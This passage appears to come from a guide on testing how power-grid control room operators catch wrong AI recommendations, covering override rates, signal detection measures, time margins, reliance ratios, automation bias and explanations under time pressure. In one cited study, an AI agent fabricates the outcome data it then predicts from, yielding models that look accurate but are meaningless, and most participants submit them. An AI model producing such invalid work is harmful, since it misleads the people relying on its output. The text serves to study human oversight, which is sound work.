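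Participants usually didn't realize they had missed something. In 79% of the failed trials, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five, so testers can't replace these measurements by asking operators how sure they feel. Counting clicks wouldn't work either, because participants who fixed the error spent 62% of the time without typing, presumably reading and thinking, compared with 43% for those who missed it.

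Grid testers can use the method of counting losses at each step, but the 39% figure does not carry over to control rooms. Most participants were programmers of intermediate skill, and the share of errors fixed ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task.

### The reject button and the ability to use it

A developer can truthfully say that operators may reject any recommendation, even if hardly anyone could do so sensibly in six minutes. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) gives four conditions for effective oversight: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Control room operators meet these conditions if they can change what happens, can find out what they need to know, can act on their own judgement under pressure and want to do the job properly. A reject button adds a little causal power but doesn't help with the other three conditions.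 *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds that a person needs the opportunity, capability and resources to intervene. For the operator in the example, the resources include a power plant with spare capacity.

Testers can use two versions of the same scenario to find out whether operators fail to override wrong advice because they miss the error or because they can't carry out a better action in time. In one version, testers tell the operator at the start that the advice is wrong and ask for a better action. In the other, they say nothing. Suppose all eight operators order a sound alternative in time when they know about the error, but only three do when they don't. Then the controls and available alternatives are adequate, and the operators' difficulty is in noticing and diagnosing the error. If only four succeed even when they know, better warnings about errors will not be enough. An operator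 who gets both versions needs a different scenario for each.

### The time margin

The time margin is the time an operator has left after ordering a sound action:

time margin = time available − time used

In the example, the time available is six minutes. If the operator orders the redispatch after four and a half minutes, the margin is one and a half minutes; if the order comes after seven minutes, the margin is minus one minute. The six minutes already allow for carrying out the redispatch, so subtracting that time again would count it twice.

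An average margin can hide failures. If six operators have 2.5 minutes left and two are half a minute late, the average is 1.75 minutes left, although a quarter of the operators failed. Testers should therefore publish every margin and how many were below zero. Operators who never reject the advice have no rejection time from which to calculate a margin. They must be counted as failures, because leaving them out would make the result look better as more people missed the error.

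Recording when the operator completes each step shows which steps took longest. An operator might open the SCADA diagram after 1.5 minutes, identify line 6 after 3, choose redispatch after 4 and give the order after 4.5. A clearer time stamp on the advice could get the operator to the diagram sooner, and a prepared redispatch plan would help with the choice.

Checking advice also uses up the time an operator has to act. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, gave 20 professionals 30 minutes and an AI agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data did not record who had left, which was stated in the task description. The agent usually invented that information from the same figures it then used for prediction, so the model looked very accurate but was meaningless. Of the 15 participants who submitted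 a trained model, 11 had this flaw in their work. Participants who delegated more completed more of the task but were more likely to submit invalid work, while experts examined the output more often and finished less. A grid operator who checks right advice for so long that the order comes too late has also failed, so testers need to know the time margin for right advice as well.

### Why the override rate misleads

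The simplest statistic is the override rate, the share of recommendations that operators reject. It is easy to collect but nearly useless on its own. Suppose two operators each receive 50 recommendations, and 10 of them are wrong.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 4 of 40 | 9 of 40 |
| Override rate | 22% | 22% |
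| Correct responses | 43 of 50 (86%) | 33 of 50 (66%) |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | about 1.8 | about −0.1 |
| Response criterion | about 0.4 | about 0.8 |

Both reject 11 recommendations. But Operator B does worse than someone who accepts everything, who would be correct 40 times out of 50.

The last two rows come from signal detection theory, which describes how people tell a signal from noise. *Keeping an Eye on AI* describes monitoring AI systems as this kind of task. The theory assumes that every recommendation arouses some suspicion in the operator. Wrong recommendations arouse more on average, but the amounts vary, and some wrong recommendations arouse less suspicion than some right ones. The operator rejects any recommendation that arouses more than a certain level of suspicion.

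Sensitivity, written *d′* and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages and measures how well the operator can tell wrong advice from right. The response criterion is the level of suspicion at which the operator starts to reject advice. An operator who catches more errors may have become better at telling wrong advice from right, which is an improvement in judgement, or may just be rejecting more advice overall.

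To calculate both, testers need the hit rate *H*, the share of wrong recommendations that the operator rejects, and the false alarm rate *F*, the share of right ones rejected. They convert each share into a *z* value, its position on a bell curve measured in standard deviations. A share of 50% has a *z* of 0, 84% has a *z* of about 1 and 16% about −1. Then

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion = −(*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)) / 2

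For Operator A, *H* is 0.7 and *F* is 0.1, so *d′* = 0.52 − (−1.28) = 1.8. For Operator B, *H* is 0.2 and *F* is 0.225, so *d′* = −0.84 − (−0.76), or about −0.1. A *d′* of zero means that the operator rejects wrong and right advice equally often. A criterion of zero is neutral, a negative one means that the operator leans towards rejecting advice, and a positive one, which both operators have, means that the operator leans towards accepting it.

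Chen and colleagues found a case where the criterion shifted a lot but the hit rate barely changed. Their overseers were five language models checking restaurant recommendations, so the result is not evidence about people. When a recommendation came with a longer account of how carefully someone had checked it, the models together still rejected at least 99% of wrong recommendations. But the most affected model also rejected 96% of the right ones, up from 58%, and a test that counted only caught errors would have missed this.

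If an operator rejects all ten wrong recommendations, *z*(*H*) is infinite. A common correction is to add 0.5 to each number of rejections and 1 to each total, so that 10 out of 10 becomes 10.5 out of 11. With only ten wrong recommendations, the 95% interval for Operator A's *d′* still runs from roughly 0.8 to 2.8. Testers who show each operator only two or three wrong recommendations should not calculate a *d′* for each person. They can pool the operators' counts, although pooling people with different criteria tends to underestimate *d′*.

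Signal detection measures also don't account for timing. If two of Operator A's seven rejections of wrong recommendations came too late, the hit rate would still be 70%, but at most 50% of the cases with wrong recommendations would have ended well. Testers therefore need the time margin as well as *d′*.

### Recording the operator's own decision first

Even a correct response can have little to do with the tool. An operator who accepts right advice may have planned the same action anyway. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask for a person's own decision before the advice appears, and then for a final decision. From these they calculate two ratios:

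relative AI reliance = cases in which the person was wrong, received right advice and adopted it / all cases in which the person was wrong and the advice was right

relative self-reliance = cases in which the person was right, received wrong advice and kept to their own decision / all cases in which the person was right and the advice was wrong

Suppose Operator A's own plan was sound in six of the ten cases with wrong advice, and the operator kept to it in five of those six. Relative self-reliance is 5/6, or 83%. In the 40 cases with right advice, the operator's own plan was unsound in eight, and the operator switched to the tool's plan in four of those eight. Relative AI reliance is 4/8, or 50%. This operator resists bad advice well but takes good advice only half the time when their own plan is unsound, a difference that *d′* alone would not have shown.

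Schemmer and colleagues tested the ratios on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Half of the advice was wrong. Without explanations, participants kept a correct decision in 72% of cases when the advice was wrong, but changed a wrong decision in only 30% of cases when the advice was right. Their accuracy with the AI was 54%, slightly below the 55.5% they had reached alone. Online workers judging reviews differ greatly from grid operators, but the experiment shows that a tool can fail to help even when people resist most of its errors.

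*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also uses a simpler measure alongside these ratios, the switch fraction, which is the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer. Like the override rate, it counts good and bad decisions together. In the 14 cases that count for Operator A's two ratios, it would include all five of the operator's switches, although four were for the better and one was for the worse.

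The ratios leave out the other 36 of the 50 trials, including those in which the operator and the tool both started out wrong. On the grid, such cases can be the most dangerous, because a wrong measurement may have misled both. Researchers disagree on how to score them. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, considers a person who starts out wrong, receives wrong advice and still ends up right. One approach counts this as appropriate reliance, another counts it as beneficial under-reliance, and the two ratios leave it out. The review finds little research on whether any of these approaches is valid across different kinds of work.

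Asking operators for a plan before they see the advice also changes the behaviour under test. Stating a plan gives them something to compare the advice with, which they may lack on shift, so the test will probably overstate how many errors they catch. The question uses up some of the six minutes too. Testers can use this two-step method in a separate set of trials, with the simulator paused for the first answer, and leave the main override trials undisturbed. They have to count any action that clears the overload without causing a new violation as a right decision, because a grid problem often has several sound solutions.

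### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

The ratios use a person's first decision to estimate what that person would do without the tool. Experiments in air traffic control suggest that this estimate is only approximate. Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013), in *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*, tested 16 professional controllers, who had to keep aircraft apart. The researchers recorded how each controller solved a conflict between two aircraft. Later they presented the same conflict in a disguised form, with advice that appeared to come from automation. Some of this advice replayed the controller's own solution. Controllers accepted matching advice more often than differing advice and responded to it faster, but in 25% of cases they rejected their own earlier solution.

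Westin, Borst and Hilburn looked at three explanations for this in a follow-up with 14 Swedish controllers, *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*. One was that controllers are inconsistent, so they had each controller solve the same conflict four times without advice. Ten controllers were consistent all four times in at least one respect, such as which aircraft they turned, and the other four were consistent three times. A controller who departs from their usual solution one time in four would produce the 25% without any distrust of automation, but most were steadier than that, so inconsistency probably explains only part of it.

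The researchers also told five experienced controllers that some advice came from a colleague and some from automation. In questionnaires, the controllers viewed the colleague more favourably, but five people are too few for a firm conclusion. Nine trainees tried two displays, one of which showed more about the surrounding traffic, and behaved much the same with both. *Automation transparency and personalized decision support* reports that the nine trainees accepted matching advice more often, by about as much as in earlier studies, but with so few people the difference was not statistically significant.

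Grid testers should measure how much operators' choices vary without the tool before they interpret rejections of right advice. If operators who repeat a scenario without the tool choose a different but still sound action 20% of the time, rejecting right advice at a similar rate does not necessarily mean that they distrust the tool.

Recording only whether operators followed the advice also exaggerates disagreement, because raising a recommended 80 megawatts of redispatch to 100 counts the same as discarding the plan. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, reports a later experiment in which 34 controllers received advice from machine learning. It distinguishes controllers who accepted the advice, changed the heading slightly, reversed the direction of the turn, changed altitude instead or, at one of the two sites,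 rejected the advice altogether. A grid version could distinguish operators who change the amount of redispatch, choose a different power plant or abandon redispatch for switching.

The follow-up told controllers that the advice would always solve the conflict, so it could measure whether they rejected advice needlessly but not whether they would catch an error. If people accept advice more readily when it resembles their own habits, they may also be more likely to accept wrong advice that resembles them. Testers can check this by recording how each operator usually handles an overload and then planting an error in advice that follows the same approach.

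### Errors of omission and commission

Accepting wrong advice can do much more harm than rejecting sound advice, which usually wastes money or time. Automation bias makes people more likely to accept wrong advice. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka distinguishes two errors that result from this bias. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the automated aid does not alert them to it. They make a commission error when they follow a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it or despite contradictory information. On the grid, an operator who overlooks an overload because no warning appeared makes an omission error, and one who follows wrong advice to open line 5 without checking it makes a commission error.

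In Skitka's first experiment, 80 students played a simplified flight simulation. They kept a symbol on a moving target, watched four gauges and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a point on the map. Half had an aid that announced these events. It failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and the map were always right.

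| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, out of the six that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses, out of 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students without the aid missed 3% of the six unannounced events, while those with it missed 41%, so the events were easy to see and the aid caused most of the misses. Only one person resisted all six wrong instructions. On average, the students believed that about 82% of the aid's instructions were correct, when the real figure was 94%, which suggests that people can underestimate a tool and still follow its advice. But the students with the aid also did better overall, so a company that looked only at total performance would have good reason to install it.

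A second experiment, with 144 students, tested several safeguards. Half of the crews had one person and half had two. Some displays added the word "Verify" to each instruction, and some students were taught in training that they must verify every instruction. None of these measures reduced either type of error. Training that described omission and commission errors did reduce commission errors, from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but not omission errors. The result suggests that a second operator may not be an effective safeguard in a control room. The evidence for this is not very strong, because the second student also had a sheet of multiplication problems to solve, and neither student had the training or responsibility of a professional.

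People make commission errors for different reasons. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes weak automation bias, when people don't consult evidence within easy reach, from strong automation bias, when they know the evidence and follow the tool anyway. In the five-step account, an operator with weak bias fails at noticing and one with strong bias fails at deciding. Operators may also misunderstand the evidence. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, programmers produced evidence of the error in 35 trials but did not recognise what it meant in five of them. Only the interview after the trial can show whether an operator deferred to the tool or misunderstood the evidence.

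Testers should also report omission and commission errors separately. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on avoiding drone collisions, starts from earlier findings that missed warnings and false alarms affect users differently. Operators may learn to ignore a tool that often warns needlessly, and they may stop looking for problems themselves if the tool rarely misses any.

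### More automation and worse recovery

Automation bias might get worse as tools take over more of the work. Human factors researchers call this the degree of automation, which rises as a system moves from collecting information to analysing it, choosing an action and finally carrying it out. A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments, in fields including aviation and process control, that compared at least two degrees of automation. A higher degree was associated with better performance while the automation worked (rank correlation +0.51, on a scale from −1 to +1) and worse performance when it failed and people had to take over (−0.34).

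The contrast was sharper in the six experiments that crossed the boundary from analysing information to choosing an action, with correlations of +0.68 and −0.90. On the grid, this boundary separates a tool that ranks dangerous contingencies from one that recommends a switching action. The −0.90 comes from only two experiments, because the other four did not measure performance after a breakdown. Most participants across the 18 experiments were students. The figures also may not predict how well operators override wrong advice, which looks just like right advice and so is harder to notice than a complete breakdown.

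Jamieson and Skraaning also question whether such data can predict performance in any reasonably complex system, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. They prefer to build up knowledge from research in complex settings. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends the model behind the trade-off and argues that simplifying some parts and extending others can meet some of the criticism. A grid company does not have to settle this dispute. If it plans to let a tool move from ranking problems to recommending actions, it can test its own operators on the same seeded errors in both modes.

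### Do better tools make the remaining errors harder to catch?

If people check less as a tool becomes more reliable, they are most likely to miss the first failure after a long faultless run. In a recent experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed a hidden error in 12 of 24 trials when it came directly after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but in only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. A single success seems to have been enough to make them check less carefully. However, those 11 trials came from six people, and over the whole experiment participants fixed about the same share of errors before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%).

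Signal detection theory predicts a fall in the catch rate even for a perfectly rational operator. If *w* is the share of advice that is wrong, the criterion that keeps total costs lowest is

best criterion = ln[((1 − *w*) / *w*) × (cost of a needless rejection / cost of a missed error)] / *d′*

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose that missing an error costs 20 times as much as rejecting right advice, and that *d′* stays at 1.8 whatever the tool's accuracy.

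| | 20% of advice is wrong | 2% of advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Best criterion | −0.9 | 0.5 |
| Wrong advice caught | 96% | 66% |
| Right advice rejected | 50% | 8% |
| Missed errors per 1,000 recommendations | 7 | 7 |

The operator is equally good at telling wrong advice from right in both columns. When errors are rare, the operator's suspicions are usually false alarms, so it is better to reject advice less often, and the operator then catches a smaller share of the errors. In this example, the more accurate tool makes a tenth as many errors, but the operator misses the same number. The only improvement is that needless rejections fall from about 400 to 80.

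Companies have no reason to keep a tool inaccurate so that operators stay alert, because greater accuracy can make up for less checking. Suppose that 10% of a tool's advice is wrong and operators catch 80% of the errors, so they miss 20 in 1,000 recommendations. If the developers reduce the error rate to 2%, the tool makes only 20 errors in 1,000, and operators would miss no more than before even if they stopped checking altogether. Skitka's students also did better overall with an imperfect aid than without one.

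This reply holds only if the remaining errors do no more harm on average than the ones already removed. That is doubtful on the grid. Developers will remove errors in common situations first, because they have the most data on them, so the remaining errors will tend to occur in unusual situations, such as storms with several lines out. Operators are busy at those times, the usual checks may fail for the same reason as the tool, and a wrong switching action can do the most damage. If each remaining error is three times as harmful, the same 20 missed errors do three times the harm. Operators' loss of manual skill over the years could make this worse.

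Another reply is that a lower catch rate can have different causes, some of them easy to treat. If only the criterion has moved, operators can still recognise errors but need a reason to look for them, which a warning about old data could provide. If *d′* has fallen because the remaining errors leave fewer traces, telling operators to be careful will mostly make them reject more correct advice. Explanations might supply the missing evidence, but testers would have to show that operators can use them in the time available.

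To find out which is happening, testers can give all operators the same errors but vary how much right advice comes first. Half might meet their first seeded error in the fourth trial and the others in the twenty-fourth. Because the errors are identical, a lower catch rate in the later group points to reduced checking, and testers can use the log to see whether those operators opened fewer displays. At ten minutes a trial, the longer run takes about four hours, so a company could spread it over several training days. Eight operators would give only four first errors in each group, far too few for a reliable *d′*, so companies that use the same tool would have to pool their results.

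## Testing whether explanations are understood when time is short

An explanation is anything a tool displays to help an operator judge its advice. One that works well when the operator has time to study it may be useless during an overload, so testers have to measure understanding under time pressure.

### What a grid explanation can contain

In the example of the three parallel lines, the tool recommends opening line 5 to relieve line 2, but its data do not show that line 6 is out of service. The table shows what the operator would learn from different explanations of this recommendation.

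| Explanation | Example | Does it expose the error? |
|---|---|---|
| The overload | Line 2 is at 134.8% of its limit. | No. The overload is real, but this is only a reason to act, not a reason to open line 5. |
| Factors behind the advice | Line 6 is in service and will take part of the flow. | Yes, if the operator compares it with the SCADA diagram |
| Confidence | The tool is 90% sure. | Probably not. The figure may stay high if its calculation ignores the age of the data. |
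| Alternatives | Redispatch would also clear the overload, at a higher cost. | No, but it gives the operator a sound action to fall back on. |
| Simulated effect of the action | Line 4 will carry 88% of its limit. | Only if the simulation uses current data, which would give 115% |

Developers can therefore add a lot to an explanation without making this error easier to catch. Fluent text can even hide a weak case. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues point out in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) that a language model can write more or less persuasively regardless of its confidence in its prediction.

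Another kind, the counterfactual explanation, describes a change in the situation that would change the advice, such as "Without line 6, the tool would recommend redispatch." That explanation would lead the operator directly to the error. But many changes could alter the advice, and an equally true explanation about lower demand would not help the operator find the error. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies for Power Grid Operations*, Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini plan to develop counterfactual explanations for AI agents that control a grid. They have trained agents on a small grid with six substations but have not yet tested explanations with operators.

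### A time budget for checking advice

Suppose operators have 15 minutes to clear an overload. They need three minutes to diagnose the problem and six for coordination and switching, and they want to keep two minutes in reserve. That leaves

15 − 3 − 6 − 2 = 4 minutes

to choose an action. The tool proposes three options, and checking one in the study program takes 90 seconds. Two checks take three minutes, and a third would finish half a minute too late. The operator can check only two of the three options and has one minute left for reading.

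These figures are invented, but they show what an explanation costs. If the operator reads about all three options first, the number of checks that still fit is

checks = (240 seconds − reading time) / 90 seconds, rounded down

| Reading time per option | Simulation checks that still fit |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 seconds | 2 |
| 21 to 50 seconds | 1 |
| More than 50 seconds | 0 |

An operator reading four words a second can read about 80 words in 20 seconds. A longer explanation leaves the operator time for one fewer check of the actual grid, but it can still be worth reading if it makes a check unnecessary. An operator who sees within 20 seconds that one option depends on line 6 can discard it and simulate the other two, so all three get some scrutiny.

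The calculation may also show that the explanation is not the main problem. If the company speeds up its study program so that a check takes 60 seconds, the operator can spend 20 seconds reading about each option and still simulate all three. Testers should fill in the budget with times from their own logs, including the slower operators' times as well as the average, because a plan that fits only the average operator will give many others too little time.

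### Creating time pressure in a test

The simplest way to create time pressure is to set a deadline. *Offloading Score* (2026) gave people either one or four hours to build a web application with AI tools. Grid testers can set a deadline without an artificial countdown by changing how long the remedy takes. If the redispatch took five minutes instead of nine, operators would have ten minutes to decide instead of six.

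Testers can also make events move faster. A line at 94% of its limit reaches 100% in six minutes if the flow rises by one percentage point a minute, and in two minutes if it rises by three. A storm or a steep evening rise in demand can realistically create this kind of pressure. Faster events also make explanations go out of date while operators are reading them.

The third method keeps the deadline unchanged and gives operators parallel tasks, such as phone calls, unrelated alarms or a field crew waiting for an instruction. Testers should log how long each interruption lasts. Otherwise they can't tell whether an operator misunderstood the explanation or never had time to read it.

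Some laboratory methods do not suit control rooms. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), pairs of photographs disappeared after two, five or ten seconds, and participants then had to decide from memory. Grid displays stay on the screen, so operators can look again.

Time pressure can also affect how people work after it ends. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2023) first had 159 people solve puzzles in four five-minute blocks, with on-screen timers in every other block. Once people had worked with timers, they kept working fast after the timers disappeared. In a second experiment, each person then worked either with timers throughout or without them.

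Eight operators are too few to split into two groups. They can all do the relaxed trials first, for instance during the desktop walkthrough, and then the timed trials, with different scenarios of similar difficulty. Practice will help them in the later, timed trials, so this order can't measure exactly how much harm time pressure does, but it is good enough for finding why an explanation failed. An explanation that operators misread at a desk needs to be clearer, while one they fail to understand only under time pressure probably needs to be shorter.

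### Three tests of understanding

Testers can ask operators to **predict the tool's next output**. They show a new grid situation, for example the same overload with a crew at work on line 5, and ask which of four actions the tool will recommend. Operators who guess will be right a quarter of the time, so testers should correct for that:

corrected score = (share correct − share expected from guessing) / (1 − share expected from guessing)

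If eight operators answer four questions each and get 20 of the 32 right, the share correct is 62.5% and the corrected score is 50%. Operators may also predict the advice from their own knowledge of the grid. Testers therefore need to ask the same questions of operators who have seen the advice without the explanation. Only the difference between the scores is evidence that the explanation helped.

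The next test is to ask operators **what would change the advice**, for example, "Would the tool still recommend opening line 5 if line 6 were out of service?" Testers can find the correct answer by changing that input and running the tool again. The rerun also tests the explanation. If the explanation gives line 6 as the main reason but the advice stays the same without line 6, it does not describe how the tool works and will mislead operators who believe it.

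The most important test is whether operators catch a wrong recommendation. Testers seed an error, and the explanation shown with it must be the one the tool would really produce, because a tester who writes it by hand can easily make the error too obvious or too hard to spot.

Operators can do well on the first two tests and still accept bad advice. Marusich and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which stories written by a language model greatly improved people's understanding of a model's reasoning but did not change how often they agreed with it. Someone may fully understand how a tool reaches its conclusions without thinking to check its input data.

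Questions about prediction and changed advice take time to answer, so testers should not ask them during the minutes they are measuring. They can show the explanation for a fixed period, such as the 20 seconds from the time budget, then pause the simulator, cover the screens and ask the questions. They should use seeded errors in separate, uninterrupted trials.

It also helps to know which parts of an explanation operators read. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, had participants uncover an X-ray image bit by bit with the mouse to see how much of it each person inspected before deciding. Grid testers can put each part of an explanation behind a click and log the clicks. Clicking takes a little time, so they should use this method while comparing designs and remove the clicks for the final test.

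### Why "I found it clear" measures something else

Asking operators whether an explanation was clear is quicker than any of these tests, and researchers often do little more. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found that only 128 of the papers it examined (0.7%) had tested their explanations on people. Many of those 128 just asked participants whether they thought the output was explainable, or had them compare the explanation with an obviously worse one.

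An operator may understand the explanation "Opening line 5 moves part of the flow to line 6" and give it full marks for clarity without knowing that it is false because line 6 is out of service. Such a rating measures how clear the wording is, but the company needs to know whether the explanation helps operators make good decisions.

Higher ratings can even go with worse performance. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 online workers to look at photographs of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of them based on a misidentified ingredient. Participants who said they trusted the AI more, or would like to use it often, did worse when it was wrong. Those who found the task more difficult were better at identifying the right ingredient in these cases. These are only correlations, but a plausible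 explanation is that checking is tiring, so people who don't check find the task more pleasant.

Another weakness of expert ratings is that experts disagree. For *Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (2026), four control engineers, a mathematician and two psychologists rated explanations of automatic control decisions for clarity, accuracy, trust and usefulness, and their agreement was low. The paper attributes this partly to their different jobs, since theorists want the mathematics and practitioners want to know what to do. Ratings can't replace the three tests, but they can help a developer find a confusing label or show that operators dislike a tool, which may then go unused.

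### Does time pressure make people rely more on AI?

The results on whether time pressure increases reliance are less uniform than *Offloading Score* suggests, and they depend on when the pressure comes. The paper calls the evidence for an increase robust and cites seven studies.

In the second experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, 316 people spent 20 minutes on puzzles in which they played doctors and followed a set of rules to prescribe medicine to aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%, always with a short explanation. Some participants saw the advice at once, and others had to give their own answer first. Each pair of figures in the table shows the result without timers, then with them.

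| | No AI | Advice at once | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, out of 1 | 0.66 / 0.51 | 0.77 / 0.74 | 0.79 / 0.76 |
| Seconds per puzzle | 86 / 44 | 76 / 41 | 79 / 55 |
| Wrong or second-best advice followed | – | 41% / 59% | 36% / 44% |

With timers, people who saw the advice immediately worked almost twice as fast and lost little accuracy, but they followed poor advice much more often. A company that measured only speed and average score would miss this increase. The first experiment found no clear increase, perhaps because the same people worked both with and without timers.

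Professionals show a smaller effect. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, and to do so again at least two weeks later with AI advice. Half of the estimates had a time limit. The researchers measured reliance as

reliance = |*F* − *I*| / (|*F* − *I*| + |*F* − *A*|)

where *I* is the person's first estimate, *A* the advice and *F* the final estimate. Zero means that the person ignored the advice and one means that they adopted it completely. The measure also suits redispatch. An operator who planned 60 megawatts, received advice to use 100 and ordered 90 has a reliance of 30 / (30 + 10) = 0.75. Its weakness is that it ignores direction, so an operator who reacts to the same advice by going down to 20 megawatts still scores 0.33.

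*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), an earlier paper by the same group that apparently uses the same 560 assessments, reports average reliance of 0.49 without a time limit and 0.55 with one. Experts replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one in about 7% of cases. This did not happen more often under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger. More experienced experts relied less on the AI, which is mildly encouraging for control rooms.

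Hua and colleagues had 129 people decide whether two photographs showed the same person, first alone and then with advice from a simulated face recognition system. The system was right 92.3% of the time, and participants knew this. Advice helped most when they had seen the photographs for only two seconds. Wrong advice lowered their accuracy at every viewing time. An initial experiment with easier faces showed the same pattern, but the effects were not statistically significant.

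Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separately limited the time people had to form their own answer and the time they had to reconsider it after seeing the AI's suggestion. The effect of the first limit depended on the task, while the second had a clearer effect. People followed the AI more often when they had longer to reconsider, and tended to keep their first answer when rushed.

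Most of these results make sense if people in a hurry keep the first answer they have, whether it is their own or the AI's. On the grid, a fast tool's advice will often appear before operators have a plan, so time pressure will probably make them rely on the advice more. Operators who already have a plan may be too slow to give it up for a better one. Testers can look for both problems by recording whether operators had a plan when the advice appeared.

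### Making people think first

If the problem is that advice arrives before operators have formed their own view, the tool could delay it. Designers call this a cognitive forcing function, a feature that interrupts a quick decision to make the person think. Buçinca and colleagues tested three, in which participants had to click to see the AI's suggestion, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds. Other participants saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately, in some cases with a confidence figure when the AI was uncertain.

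| When the AI was wrong | Suggestion at once | Forced to think first | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified the right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Chose the AI's ingredient | 64% | 48% | – |

When the AI's advice was wrong, the share of people who identified the right ingredient more than tripled if they were forced to think, but they still did far worse than people without any AI. Across all questions, the two ways of presenting advice gave practically the same result (56% and 57%). The benefit appears only when the advice is wrong, so a test without seeded errors would not show it.

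Participants in that experiment had no deadline. Two laboratory experiments on luggage screening compared automated advice given before and after participants inspected an X-ray image themselves, with either 4.5 or 9 seconds per image. The shorter time made decisions worse when participants had no advice or received it before their own inspection, but did no measurable harm when the advice came afterwards. Even so, people and automation together mostly did worse than the automation would have done alone.

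Holding back advice slows decisions. In the second experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, people under time pressure took 14 seconds longer per puzzle, about a third more, when they had to answer before seeing the advice. A 30-second wait would use an eighth of the four-minute time budget. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which reviews earlier work, also warns that too much interruption can increase mental workload and worsen performance.

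Designers may be able to limit the time lost when operators answer before seeing the tool's recommendation. Operators have to spend about three minutes on diagnosis anyway, so the tool could show the overload and the relevant measurements immediately but its recommendation only after the operator has entered a first idea. This avoids a delay only if the operator would not have used the recommendation to diagnose the problem faster, which a test can show. The tool could also slow operators down only in some cases. Swaroop and colleagues found that among people who tended to follow poor advice, answering first raised accuracy on hard puzzles from 55% to 70%, while on easy ones it only took longer. This was an exploratory analysis of part of their data, so it needs confirmation. A grid tool could likewise ask for the operator's plan only when its data are old or the grid is in an unusual state.

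### Do explanations help people catch errors?

The experiments by Buçinca, Swaroop and their colleagues don't test this, because everyone who received advice also received an explanation. Marusich and colleagues compared advice with and without explanations. They asked 320 people to predict whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned more than a certain income, and showed them predictions from a language model that was right roughly 70% of the time. A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction, and the others also saw an explanation that was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive.

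Explanations made no significant difference to accuracy, but they made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. The more persuasive explanations may also have slowed people down and made it harder for them to tell right predictions from wrong ones, but this result is exploratory. The text appeared word by word, and the researchers started timing only when it was complete. Grid testers should start timing when the first word appears, because an overload continues while the text is appearing.

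Other researchers have found that explanations reduce reliance on wrong advice when they make the advice easier to check. On this view, people skip checks because checking takes effort. If the explanation is a paragraph about why opening line 5 is sensible, the operator still has to run a 90-second simulation to check the advice. A display that shows "Assumes line 6 in service, data ten minutes old" lets the operator find the error with one look at the SCADA diagram. The narratives that Marusich and colleagues tested were mostly of the first kind, giving reasons for a prediction that participants had no quick way to verify.

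Quick checks are probably necessary under time pressure, but they are not always enough. In the meal experiment, the explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. When the AI was wrong, the list left out the ingredient on the plate that was highest in carbohydrates. Comparing the list with the photograph would have taken seconds, but only 8% of answers identified the right ingredient when the suggestion appeared immediately. The participants were online workers with little at stake, and grid operators have much better reasons to look. Even so, testers can't assume operators will make a check just because it is easy.

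The two positions lead to different predictions, so a grid test can distinguish between them by comparing advice with and without the explanation, both when the advice is right and when it is wrong. In this invented example, 10 of every 100 recommendations are wrong, and accepting a wrong one does 20 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

| | No explanation | Persuasive text | Easily checked facts |
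|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 50% | 67% | 25% |
| Correct responses out of 100 | 77 | 84 | 80 |
| Total cost (one needless rejection = 1) | 118 | 143 | 68 |

The persuasive text produces the most correct responses but also the highest cost. It only makes operators more willing to accept advice, whether right or wrong, and their sensitivity, *d′*, stays at about 0.8. With easily checked facts, sensitivity rises to about 1.5. An experiment on detecting targets with a drone found the same trade-off when time pressure made participants depend more on an automated aid, which improved results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not.

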